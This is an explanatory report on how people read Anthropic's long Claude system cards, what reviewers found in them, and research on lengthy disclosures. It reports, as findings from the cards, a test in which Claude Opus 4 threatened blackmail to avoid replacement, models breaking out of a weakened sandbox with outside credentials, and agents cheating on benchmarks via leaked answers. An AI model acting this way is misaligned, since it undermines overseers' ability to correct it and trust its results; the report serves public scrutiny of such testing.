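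A careful reader could have spotted the contradiction between the summary, which calls the risk "low", and section 2.1.2.1, where Anthropic concludes that it "remains very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The unofficial web edition preserves both statements on the same page, but in the PDF they are more than ten pages apart. Someone who read only the summary could not have known about the contradiction.

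The mistake looks like an ordinary drafting error, and it gave nobody false reassurance because it made the model seem riskier than Anthropic thought it was. It became more confusing later in the summer, when Anthropic made the same change on purpose. The July card for Opus 5 still gave Fable 5's risk as "very low", but in August Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic's rating moved only once, upwards. But someone who saved the Fable 5 card in mid-June and read only the summaries after that would have seen the rating go from "low" to "very low" and back to "low", and could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had become more confident in July and then changed its mind.

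Anthropic could prevent this kind of error by copying the rating word for word from the section that establishes it, with the section number beside it. A reviewer would then have only two short phrases to compare. The correction doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, and the 11 June revision remains a separate file with the old wording. Anyone citing a risk level from the Fable 5 card should therefore check that the changelog in their copy has an entry for 25 June.

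## Who reads the cards?

There are no public figures on how many people read a Claude system card. Judging by what readers have published, a handful of reviewers read most of each card, and a larger group look up the parts they need. Most other people who hear about a card probably rely on one of these readers, or on a news story about a single test.

### What readers leave behind

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published download counts or a survey of readers. Its closest statement about who the cards are for is in *Model reporting and information sharing*, a page from the time of Claude 2, where it wrote that disclosures like model cards "allow oversight into a model's development and suitability for a particular use". That suggests Anthropic had overseers and customers in mind, but it doesn't show which of them read the cards.

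The rest of the evidence comes from reviews, forum comments, news stories and citations, which overrepresent people who like to write. A manager who reads forty pages and then picks a model may leave no written record, nor may a safety researcher at a rival company. A page reference is better evidence of reading than a claim to have read the card, though the writer may have found the page with a search.

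Popularity is also weak evidence of readership. On Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote on links, the Fable 5 card had 168 points within an hour, although it takes about seven hours to read. Ten minutes after the link went up, one user had posted scores from about twenty benchmarks. Another quoted the executive summary on the model's reckless actions. A third copied out the introduction's description of a safeguard that users would not see, then a passage about Mythos 5 agents shutting down other agents that shared their resources. Someone noticed that the list of blocked websites at the end of the card includes a Hacker News page.

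So people can find striking passages in a long PDF very quickly, but nobody in that thread had time to weigh them against the rest of the card. Rodriguez's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos System Card Debut* reports 505 points and 363 comments for the Mythos Preview card, but these may mostly reflect curiosity about a model that few people could use. View counts for video walkthroughs would have the same problem.

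### Reviewers who go through a card in order

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has left the fullest record of reading the cards. His reviews usually appear within days of a release and also circulate on LessWrong. He published his review of the Fable 5.2 card on 11 November 2026, two days after the model's reported release. The review has 37 headings, of which 29 include the number of the card section he is discussing, and 19 of those 29 are about alignment. He mainly wants to know whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusions about risk, and whether the decision to release the model makes sense.

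Even Mowshowitz doesn't cover everything at once. In *Claude Mythos*, he left the Mythos Preview card's sections on cyber, capabilities and staff impressions for later posts, along with a subsection on capability trends and some statistics from the appendix. Not counting the appendix, that is about 45 of roughly 245 pages. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said he had to skip some things because the card was 319 pages long, and he passed quickly over whatever had changed little since the previous three cards.

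His reviews are also much shorter than the cards. One copy of *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* has 4,544 words, about 7% of the card's estimated 65,000, though he may have read far more of the card than he wrote about. Anyone who reads only the review gets his selection from the card, and he assumes readers already know roughly what a system card contains.

Simon Willison published his notes on the Claude 4 card three days after its release, and drew on at least six of its seven chapters. He read it as a software developer would, objecting that about one prompt injection in ten still succeeded and copying out the instructions that had made the model less likely to cheat on coding tests. He also wanted numbers for Anthropic's carbon footprint. He called the document "so much fun", and nothing in his notes suggests that he found its length a burden.

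Some bloggers advertise that they read a whole card. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, by plzai, appeared no later than the day after the card came out. Nobody can check the claim, but it is possible, since reading 232 pages would take about five hours if they have as much text per page as the Fable 5 card. A post with the same title on a site for developers includes details from well inside the document, such as the new maximum image size in section 8.9 and a quotation from page 94.

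Other writers have been more selective. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, calls the card "too long to present in full" and reproduces a passage on reckless actions. In *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a forum author who had read the card comments on the alignment tests and on blind spots that an outside tester might share with Anthropic. Molyneux says in *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that he read a system card for the first time because he wouldn't get to try the model himself.

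### People who look something up

It is hard to observe whether business customers read the cards, but some companies write about the cards for them. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, published a guide for engineering teams on the day Fable 5 came out. The guide's opening figures come from pages 95, 155, 206 and 256 of the card, on prompt injection, honest summaries of code, hidden sabotage and coding ability. A team deciding how closely to supervise the model could use all four. The agency also claimed that most coverage had stopped at the main benchmark table, though it had a commercial reason to appear more thorough.

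Promptfoo, which sells AI testing tools, recommends the cards to anyone worried about an application's security, because the results can help them educate users and take precautions. Its highlights from the Claude 4 card cite pages 20, 27 and 62. Its writer jokes about spending three hours on 169 pages about a model she doesn't use. Bike4Mind keeps an archived copy of the Fable 5 card and describes it in its product documentation, so at least one software company expects to need the card again. These examples don't show how often customers read a card before buying.

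Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) is an exercise for software testers that uses several AI companies' cards as examples of how to test a product and report the results.

Organisations that score AI developers may need only one paragraph of a card, and it can be one that is useless to a regular reviewer. One question in the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is how a developer acquires its training data, and the answer quotes the Claude 4 card's account of its data sources and web crawler. Mowshowitz, who reviews the cards regularly, skips this standard text.

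Academic authors may need even less. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that most published system cards concentrate on the model and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and logging. That argument required checking which topics the cards cover, but not studying individual test results. The six people at Simula who compared the Fable 5 card with other cards had to read much more closely, because they were judging whether outsiders could verify the results.

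There is almost no public evidence that regulators read the cards. The European AI Office can get more detailed information directly from developers, so it may not depend on the cards. The US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. Simula reports that the directive cited national security, but it is unclear whether any official had used the card.

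### What reaches the news

Reporters usually write about a model within a day or two of its release, so they have little time to read the card. The Fable 5 summary gave the wrong risk level until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June. The Batch gave the correct rating, "very low", in *Behold Mythos!*, which seems to have gone out before the correction because it treats 23 June as a future date. Its writer had probably read past the summary or relied on someone who had. Even so, most of what the newsletter attributes to the card is in the first 56 pages, which cover the introduction and the RSP evaluations.

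Other articles are harder to trace to a card. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) appeared the day after the model's reported release. It gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The reporter may have taken these figures from the card, which has a section on sandbox escapes, or from Anthropic's launch material.

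The best-known story from the Claude 4 card came from a test of blackmail. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and made this threat in 84% of trials even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

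According to Promptfoo, the paragraph describing this test begins on page 27. It has about 145 words, less than half a per cent of the card's roughly 41,000. Within three days of the launch, Willison noted that the model's extreme attempts at self-preservation had already made headlines. About a week after the launch, *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* described the reality as "more nuanced" than much of what people had written.

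The missing context was elsewhere in the card. Anthropic had found that the model generally preferred ethical ways of protecting itself, and that extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit from the final version, though more common than in earlier models. The 84% applies only to a scenario Anthropic set up to test for such actions. Anthropic's "most concerning issues", quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, involved the model's willingness to follow clearly harmful instructions, not blackmail. That makes a less memorable headline, but it is arguably more relevant to the public because people with bad intentions can give such instructions.

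In April 2026, news coverage of the Mythos Preview card focused on a psychiatrist's assessment of the model. Anthropic had an outside clinical psychiatrist assess an early version for about 20 hours, looking for patterns that might reflect inner conflict. The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality with some neurotic traits, including exaggerated worry and a compulsion to please. The psychiatrist also designed emotionally charged prompts to provoke defensive replies. Another Claude model graded the replies and classed 2% of Mythos Preview's as defensive, compared with 15% of Opus 4's. Anthropic called the work exploratory and did not treat it as evidence that the model's mind works like a person's.

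This account fills parts of three pages, or about 1% of the card, while the alignment assessment fills 91 pages. Two days after the card was published, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) put the sessions in its headline, although the article opened with Anthropic's decision to restrict access to the model.

The story then spread to other sites, which may have relied on one Ars Technica journalist's reading of the card rather than the PDF itself. The Czech technology site Root.cz credited Ars Technica in a short item that said the psychiatrist had found no psychiatric disorder, although the card had ruled out only psychosis and *severe* personality disturbances. AI Apps for Authors, a site for writers, listed the Ars Technica article as its source for *Anthropic Sent Claude to Therapy*. The exercise for software testers also included the sessions in its short list of contents, but called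 the psychiatrist a psychologist.

Both stories are about Claude behaving like a person, and readers can follow them without a technical background. Neither test determined whether Anthropic could release the model. Press attention is therefore a poor guide to what matters most in a card, but it may bring in readers who would otherwise never open one. Promptfoo's writer expects novel findings to attract such readers.

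### Asking an AI model to read it

A reader can now give the whole card to an AI model. The Fable 5 card has roughly 145,000 tokens, the units in which models process text, at about four characters per token. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 accept up to a million tokens. At the June prices in *Behold Mythos!*, it would cost less than a dollar to have the cheaper Opus 4.8 read the card once.

At least one regular reviewer sometimes uses AI models to help him read the cards. Mowshowitz found that Fable 5 could help with his draft but wouldn't answer questions about its own card, so he asked Opus 4.8, which he thought did a fine job. In his review of the Fable 5.1 card, he told readers to ask an AI model if anything confused them.

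xmousia (2026), in *Deconstruct*, handed more of the work to a model, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find places where the Claude 4 card describes Claude in human terms and to test whether each description refers to a real technical process. The published record shows 67,201 tokens of input, enough for the full card and the instructions, and 7,417 of output. The record also includes a warning not to treat the result as a guarantee of accuracy. hugobowne, in *Overview*, gives a section-by-section guide to the Mythos Preview card but doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the guide.

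No one knows how common this is, because someone who uploads a PDF and asks a few questions leaves no public record, and few bloggers have a reason to admit that they didn't read the document themselves. Many people probably do it, since it takes little effort. A page reference is also weaker evidence that a person read the document, now that a model can supply one.

### Depending on a few people

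In 2026 Mowshowitz has reviewed at least the cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Other people write detailed posts about particular cards, but nobody else seems to have produced a comparable public series. His reviews appear in his newsletter, on LessWrong and through an aggregator, so a search for opinions on a card can return the same review several times.

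People who rely on him get coverage shaped by his interests. He cares most about catastrophic risk and alignment, and often leaves capabilities and model welfare for other posts. His Fable 5.2 review has a section on prompt injection, but a company that mainly wants coding scores would have to wait for a later post or open the card.

He was still publishing in November 2026, but it is risky to depend on one person to follow a company that now releases a card every few weeks. If he stopped, striking results would probably still come out, because forum users can find them within an hour. Changes between cards would be more likely to go unnoticed, because someone reading their first card can't tell that Anthropic has dropped a test or softened a sentence since the last one. An AI model could compare the two cards, but a person would still have to ask for the comparison and decide which changes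 mattered.

Anthropic would also lose informed critics. After the Mythos Preview card came out, Drake Thomas, an employee who had worked on drafts of it, asked people to point out passages that gave a misleading impression of how well the company had things under control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that, on "a quick read", the card seemed to miss the deeper meaning of the model's bad behaviour. Mowshowitz brought the exchange to a wider audience by including it in his review.

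## What have outsiders found in the long cards, and what slowed them?

Outsiders often find important passages in a Claude system card within hours or days, even when the card has hundreds of pages. The outcomes vary much more. After readers objected to a hidden safeguard in the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed it within two days. But Anthropic has not changed two positions on dangerous capabilities that a reviewer disputed, and an error stayed in the Claude 4 card for more than three months.

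| Passage | Where it was | Who noticed, and when | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on AI development | Fable 5 card, section 1.5 | Hacker News users, within an hour | Anthropic announced visible limits and rewrote the text by 11 June 2026 |
| New wording of a weapons threshold | Opus 4.8 card, RSP evaluations | Mowshowitz, apparently within twelve days | Nothing; a later card uses the new wording |
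| Decision on automated AI research | Fable 5.2 card, RSP evaluations | Mowshowitz, two days after release | No known change |
| Wrong figures for a coding test | Claude 4 card | Unclear | Anthropic corrected them in September 2025 |

### The hidden safeguard in the Fable 5 card

In the first version of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic described a new limit on using the model to develop frontier AI. If someone asked for help with such work, for example with systems for training a model across many machines, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less useful without telling them. It could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

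Someone posted a link to Anthropic's card on Hacker News at 4:58 pm on 9 June, and by 5:50 a user had quoted the passage, including the warning that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and the user would see this happen, as with requests about biology and cybersecurity.

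*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be more robust and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests for a while. Mowshowitz, who wrote the review, understood the reasoning but thought hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake. He argued that a secret limit on 0.03% of requests does more damage than an open one on 0.3%, because many more people will suspect sabotage whenever they get an odd answer.

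Anthropic almost certainly made the change because of the complaints, but it didn't mention them in its 11 June changelog or in the public statement linked there. In the changelog it attributed the new text to the new safeguard, and in the statement it apologised. Willison (2026) described "a huge outcry", and Mowshowitz wrote that the fix followed "a massive negative reaction".

The changelog also leaves out the most important fact, which is that the earlier version of the safeguard was secret. Anthropic records that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, but readers would have to follow the link to find out what the argument was about.

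Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives a different account of the discovery, in which researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly passing their requests to a weaker model. That doesn't match the original passage, where Anthropic wrote that the model would *not* fall back to another one. Few users would have encountered the limit, and those who did would have struggled to recognise it, so the card was probably the only way for most outsiders to learn about it.

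The passage was only about a dozen pages in, so a shorter card would have saved readers little time. Its placement mattered more than the card's length. The executive summary gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of what Fable 5's extra safeguards cover but doesn't mention AI development, and the changelog lists no change to that part. Mowshowitz thought that burying the disclosure in the card had further damaged trust, and a sentence in the summary would have addressed that complaint.

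A much shorter card might also have left the passage out, since a rule that affects about one request in 3,300 would be easy to drop. Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected the reaction, so it might also have misjudged what to cut. But a forty-page card with a complete list of restrictions would have contained the same facts about the rule as the 319-page card, and fewer people would have thought Anthropic was hiding them.

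### The changed threshold in the Opus 4.8 card

Version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy changed the description of CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the old description covered a model that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new one requires a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. This standard is harder to meet, because a model could help a team in many ways without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy itself but as a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card.

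Mowshowitz learned about version 3.3 from the card. He thanked Anthropic for mentioning the update there but was sorry that it hadn't done more to announce it elsewhere. Anthropic published the card on 28 May 2026, and he seems to have finished his review within twelve days, before Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

One of his two complaints was about the threshold itself. He argued that a shortage of top virologists is only one of several obstacles to making such a weapon, and that a well-funded state might manage with a group of second-tier virologists. He could see why someone might disagree.

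He also objected to the word "clarification", and that objection holds even for people who prefer the new threshold. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its own policy, so it is difficult to argue that the company had always meant CB-2 to cover only this kind of help, as "clarification" implies.

The difference mattered as early as the June card, where Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the old description of the threshold, though Anthropic didn't specify help with *new* weapons.

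A result that Mowshowitz quotes from the June card also makes the new test look less reassuring. In a planning exercise with Mythos 5, two of three teams of generalist biologists outperformed all three specialist teams. Experts estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the two-person teams produced them in 16 hours. Mowshowitz concluded that the model had probably crossed "the real CB-2", by which he meant the level of danger the threshold is supposed to represent.

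His criticism doesn't seem to have changed the policy. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still uses the new definition.

The main difficulty was that the old wording was in other documents, so a reader had to remember it or look it up. Mowshowitz had an advantage because he had reviewed the previous cards. In a shorter card, Anthropic could have stated the new threshold without mentioning any change, and he might have learned about version 3.3 much later.

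Still, 244 pages of largely familiar material must reduce the number of people who reach a change like this one. Anthropic could have printed the old and new definitions side by side in half a page, so that anyone could judge whether "clarification" was the right word.

### The decision on automated AI research

The dispute over Fable 5.2 depended on evidence from outside the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Two days later, Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the card's conclusion on misalignment but rejected its conclusion on automated AI research, in a passage headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

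He relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published four days before the model. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

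Anthropic had noticed faster progress in April, when it released Mythos Preview, but didn't attribute it to AI. *Autonomy Threat Models*, by hugobowne, lists the four reasons Anthropic gave. The table compares them with METR's findings from seven months later.

| Anthropic's reason in April 2026 | METR's finding in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specific advances by human researchers explained the gains | Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration |
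| The measure looks backward, at the work that went into building a model | The main estimate also uses the scores of finished models, but includes unreleased ones |
| Staff were about four times as productive with AI, too little to double the pace of progress | Staff using the best internal model put the figure at about twelve |
| Early claims of large contributions by AI didn't hold up | Humans still direct the work, but there are signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own |

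Anthropic may well have been right in April. METR agrees that AI wasn't the main cause at first, but thinks the balance has since changed. The productivity figures fit that account, but they are weak evidence because they come from interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

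In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the estimates in Anthropic's cards rose from at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the Haiku card. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

There are reasons to doubt this. An estimate of 1.9 is slightly less than a doubling, and not all of the increase is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of research.

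Anthropic itself has disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes this from a document the company filed ahead of its planned sale of shares to the public. Anthropic filed it a few days before METR's report came out and about a week before releasing Fable 5.2.

Both statements can be true, because a company can be close to a threshold and still below it. But a confident "no" is hard to defend on this evidence. An investor who read the filing got a clearer warning than someone who read only the card's conclusion.

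The card's length didn't stop Mowshowitz from finding the decision and objecting within two days. But outsiders lack the evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

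Changing the length of the cards would not solve that problem, but one page with the threshold, the latest estimate and its uncertainty would have made the decision easier to dispute. That page would need to include the figures themselves. Outsiders could see the estimate rise from 1.5 to 1.7 only because Anthropic had published both numbers. If it had published only its conclusions, each card would have placed the model below the threshold without showing the change.

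### Errors and changelogs

A simple mistake in the Claude 4 card went uncorrected for months. Anthropic published the card in May 2025 with incorrect results for one coding test. It printed the right figures in August, in the addendum for Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the original card until September, so the two documents gave different results for about a month.

It is unclear whether a reader or an employee noticed the problem. A reader would probably have needed to compare the two documents, and readers have little reason to check an old model's scores when a new one has just come out.

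A shorter card would have fewer numbers to get wrong and fewer places to check for this kind of error. But it might also have left out the test, and then nobody could have found the mistake. Anthropic would have avoided the problem more directly by correcting the card when it wrote the addendum.

Changelogs are the best record of how Anthropic handles errors after publication. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 card four times between 6 February and 6 March 2026. Two revisions lowered benchmark scores because an improved check had caught more cases of cheating. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the check flagged three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

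On BrowseComp, a web-search test, Anthropic handled flagged answers differently for a single agent and a team of agents. It marked the single agent's three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the team's eleven flagged answers, it blocked the leaked solutions and reran the problems, and the agents still got eight right. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent result, so the other single-agent scores may still include some cheating.

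These corrections are small, and all made the model look slightly worse, which suggests Anthropic doesn't only fix errors that hurt its image. But they came from Anthropic's own software. The changelogs don't credit anyone for reporting a mistake, so readers can't tell from them how often outsiders catch one.

Two entries suggest outside involvement. The day after releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, to match the latest version of the group's report. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added a credit to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for its part in a virology test. Each organisation had an obvious reason to read the passage about its own work.

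### How long reviews take

Anthropic usually publishes a card on the day it releases the model, so the public starts reading the card when customers start using the model. Forum users can find individual results quickly. Forty-two minutes after the link to the Fable 5 card was posted, one user had noticed that Mythos 5 scored 56.31% on a finance benchmark, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash at 57.86%. Both scores appear around page 290.

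Full reviews take days. Mowshowitz published his main review of the Opus 4.7 card on 20 April, four days after the release, and his review of the Fable 5.2 card two days after its release. Even then, he often leaves some sections for later posts.

Investigations take much longer. METR's May critique of the automated-research section in the February Risk Report appeared more than two months after the report.

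Reading time explains only part of this, since even the Fable 5 card takes about one working day to read. A reviewer also has to check claims and write the review, and METR has to get access to internal data and agree on what it can publish. If a card were forty pages long, Mowshowitz could probably post his review on the day of release, but METR would hardly be faster.

The delay matters little to a customer who can wait a week before choosing a model, but more to someone who thinks Anthropic shouldn't have released the model, because even a two-day review comes too late to prevent the release. Publishing the card a week before the model would help these critics more than halving the card's length. But some of the testing runs close to the launch, so an early card might be incomplete, and competitors would also learn what was coming.

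A finding made soon after a card's release can also go largely unnoticed. On 26 November 2025, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Hjalmar Wijk posted a thread about the card's results on AI research. According to the thread, which wunan reproduced in *wunan's shortform*, Anthropic had reported that all its tests in this area were close to their limit. The median estimate among heavy users was that the model had doubled their productivity. Wijk suspected these estimates were inflated, but he thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon. wunan was surprised not to have seen more discussion.

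METR later dated the acceleration to October 2025, the month before Wijk's thread. The Opus 4.5 card opened with an abstract that mostly listed its contents, so the result was easy to miss. A summary that included the result might have started the debate earlier. But Wijk could make his argument only because the card had the survey figures and test results, which a short card might have left out.

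### Sections that reviewers skip

Mowshowitz skips material he thinks he has read before. He wrote that he would focus on "the delta" for Opus 4.8 and on "what is new" for Fable 5.2. A new card comes out every few weeks, so he would struggle to keep up if he read everything, and most of the time he probably loses nothing by skipping.

Readers who skip a section because it looks unchanged may miss a change. Mowshowitz skipped the introduction to the Opus 5 card as unchanged, but Anthropic had removed its subsection on novel safeguards. Six weeks earlier, that subsection had described the hidden limit on AI development, so someone who wanted to know whether similar limits applied to Opus 5 would have had good reason to look there.

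Anthropic took a similar shortcut in its testing when it omitted some manual tests for Opus 4.8 because the more capable Mythos Preview had already been through them. Mowshowitz accepted the argument but disliked the habit, since regular testing keeps people in practice. A reviewer who skips a section and a company that skips a test are both unlikely to catch mistakes in the earlier work they rely on.

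Anthropic could move the standard text to a separate page and print only what has changed in each card. Reviewers would have less to read and would be less likely to miss a new safeguard or definition when skipping familiar paragraphs.

The drawback is that Anthropic would decide what counts as a change. The Opus 4.8 card shows why this matters, because a company that regards a new threshold as a clarification might not list it. The full text lets readers compare the wording themselves. Anthropic could keep publishing the complete card and add a version that marks every difference from the previous card, though many of the differences would be trivial.

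## What does research on long disclosures suggest?

Investors miss important changes in long, repetitive company reports, even though they would make money by noticing them. Research on privacy policies suggests that length is only part of the problem, because people are slow to find information in short documents too. None of this research tested anything like a system card. Two recent scores for AI documentation measure how much a company discloses, but not how easily readers can use the information.

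### Changes that investors miss

Every US public company files an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the text of companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's reports a year earlier. Like Claude cards, 10-Ks are long, repeat a lot of text and have grown over time. They average about 44,000 words, and by the end of the period they were roughly six times as long as at the start.

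The researchers used four measures of how similar two texts are. One, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in each text. It runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. In the paper's example, "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against the same sentence with "worldwide" added, and 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales".

Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They calculated the return from buying shares in the companies that had changed least and betting against those that had changed most. After adjusting for common risk factors, this strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month, or up to about 7% a year. When companies were sorted only by changes to the section on risks, it earned 1.88 points a month, or more than 22% a year.

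On average, share prices did not react when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as the news came out elsewhere. In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter filed a 10-K that mentioned recalls 50% more often than the previous one. It also changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for one of its pumps to "substantial additional charges". Baxter's share price stayed flat for two months, then fell more than 20% in the two weeks around newspaper reports that regulators were acting against such pumps.

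Some investors did compare reports. The SEC's download records show who fetched this year's and last year's 10-K together, and the delayed price effect was weaker for companies where more investors did this. The effect was also weaker when the text included phrases such as "compared to last year". Cohen and colleagues point out that financial tables nearly always print earlier years' figures beside the new ones, but the surrounding text has no equivalent.

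Readers of Claude system cards have the same difficulty noticing changed definitions. Investors missed changes even though they had money at stake, so unpaid reviewers probably miss some too.

The size of the effect doesn't apply to system cards, though. Share prices gave the researchers an independent sign that a change had mattered, and cards have no equivalent. The tone of the changes may also differ. In the 10-Ks, 86% of changes were negative in tone, perhaps partly because shareholders sue companies that leave out bad news. A change in a 10-K is therefore usually a warning, while a change in a card could just as easily be a softened sentence. Similarity scores would be a poor way to find that sentence because they measure how much of the text is different, so a rewritten introduction would count for more than a new definition of a weapons threshold.

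### How many people open a filing

*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined server logs from the SEC's public database for 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average company's annual report 28.4 times immediately after its release. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2018), this figure covers the filing day and the day after, and the median company had nine requests on the first day.

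These figures understate readership, because investors can also get the reports from services such as Bloomberg, and one analyst who downloads a report may advise hundreds of clients. The average also includes thousands of little-known companies, while a new Claude card can attract hundreds of votes on a programmers' forum. The study shows that very few people may read a document even when it is free, public and important, but it can't show how many read a Claude card.

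It also shows that this can be measured. Anthropic could publish download counts for each card and view counts for the matching entry on its Transparency Hub. Comparing the two would show whether most readers stop at the short version, though not how much they read.

The same two researchers argued in 2014 that the Fog index, a formula that penalises long sentences and long words, suits company filings badly because many long words in finance, such as "corporation", are familiar to investors. They preferred a cruder measure, file size. The Flesch-Kincaid formula also penalises familiar long words, but file size would be a bad replacement for Claude cards because charts and other images probably take up most of the file.

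Lee's 2012 study, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, offers better evidence that length slows readers down. When a quarterly report was longer or harder to read, the company's share price reflected less of the earnings news within three days. The study doesn't show whether the length caused the delay. Companies with complicated finances may write longer reports and also be harder to value, and an AI model with more worrying behaviour may likewise need a longer card.

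### Time to read and time to find

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites and found a median of 2,514, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. With an estimated 1,462 sites a year, the total came to 244 hours per person. They put the value of that time at $781 billion for the whole country. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but 244 is the figure in its table and the one that fits its inputs.)

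By this standard, the Fable 5 card is as long as about 39 typical privacy policies. Reading every card from June to November 2026 would take perhaps 34 hours, or about 80 hours a year. That is a third of the figure for privacy policies, although a single card takes much longer to read than a single policy.

The paper's second experiment is more useful for judging the cards, because it tested how people look things up. McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six policies, asked them five multiple-choice questions about it, and discarded 44 implausible results. The longest policy, at 6,329 words, was nearly seven times as long as the shortest, at 928, but the median times for all six fell between 18 and 26 minutes.

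Participants spent a third to half of their time on the first question, which asked for the company's street address. The address was always in the last few lines, so they had to skim the whole policy to find it. They answered the other questions faster, presumably because they had learned where things were.

If the same applies to Claude cards, keeping the previous card's layout would save someone looking for one result more time than cutting the card by a third. But that is far from certain. The Fable 5 card has about fifteen times as many words as the longest policy in the experiment, and nobody would skim all of it to find one number. Privacy policies also answer simpler questions, such as whether a website uses cookies, while judging whether a model is safe enough to release requires finding and weighing several results.

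### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider examined laws that require one party to a transaction to give the other standard information, such as a lender's terms or the risks of surgery. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois, then reviewed existing studies of whether disclosure works. They concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method.

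The professors argue that too many things have to go right for disclosure to work. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it fairly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Many people don't want to make the decision. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information about their treatment but only 33 for wanting to choose it themselves.

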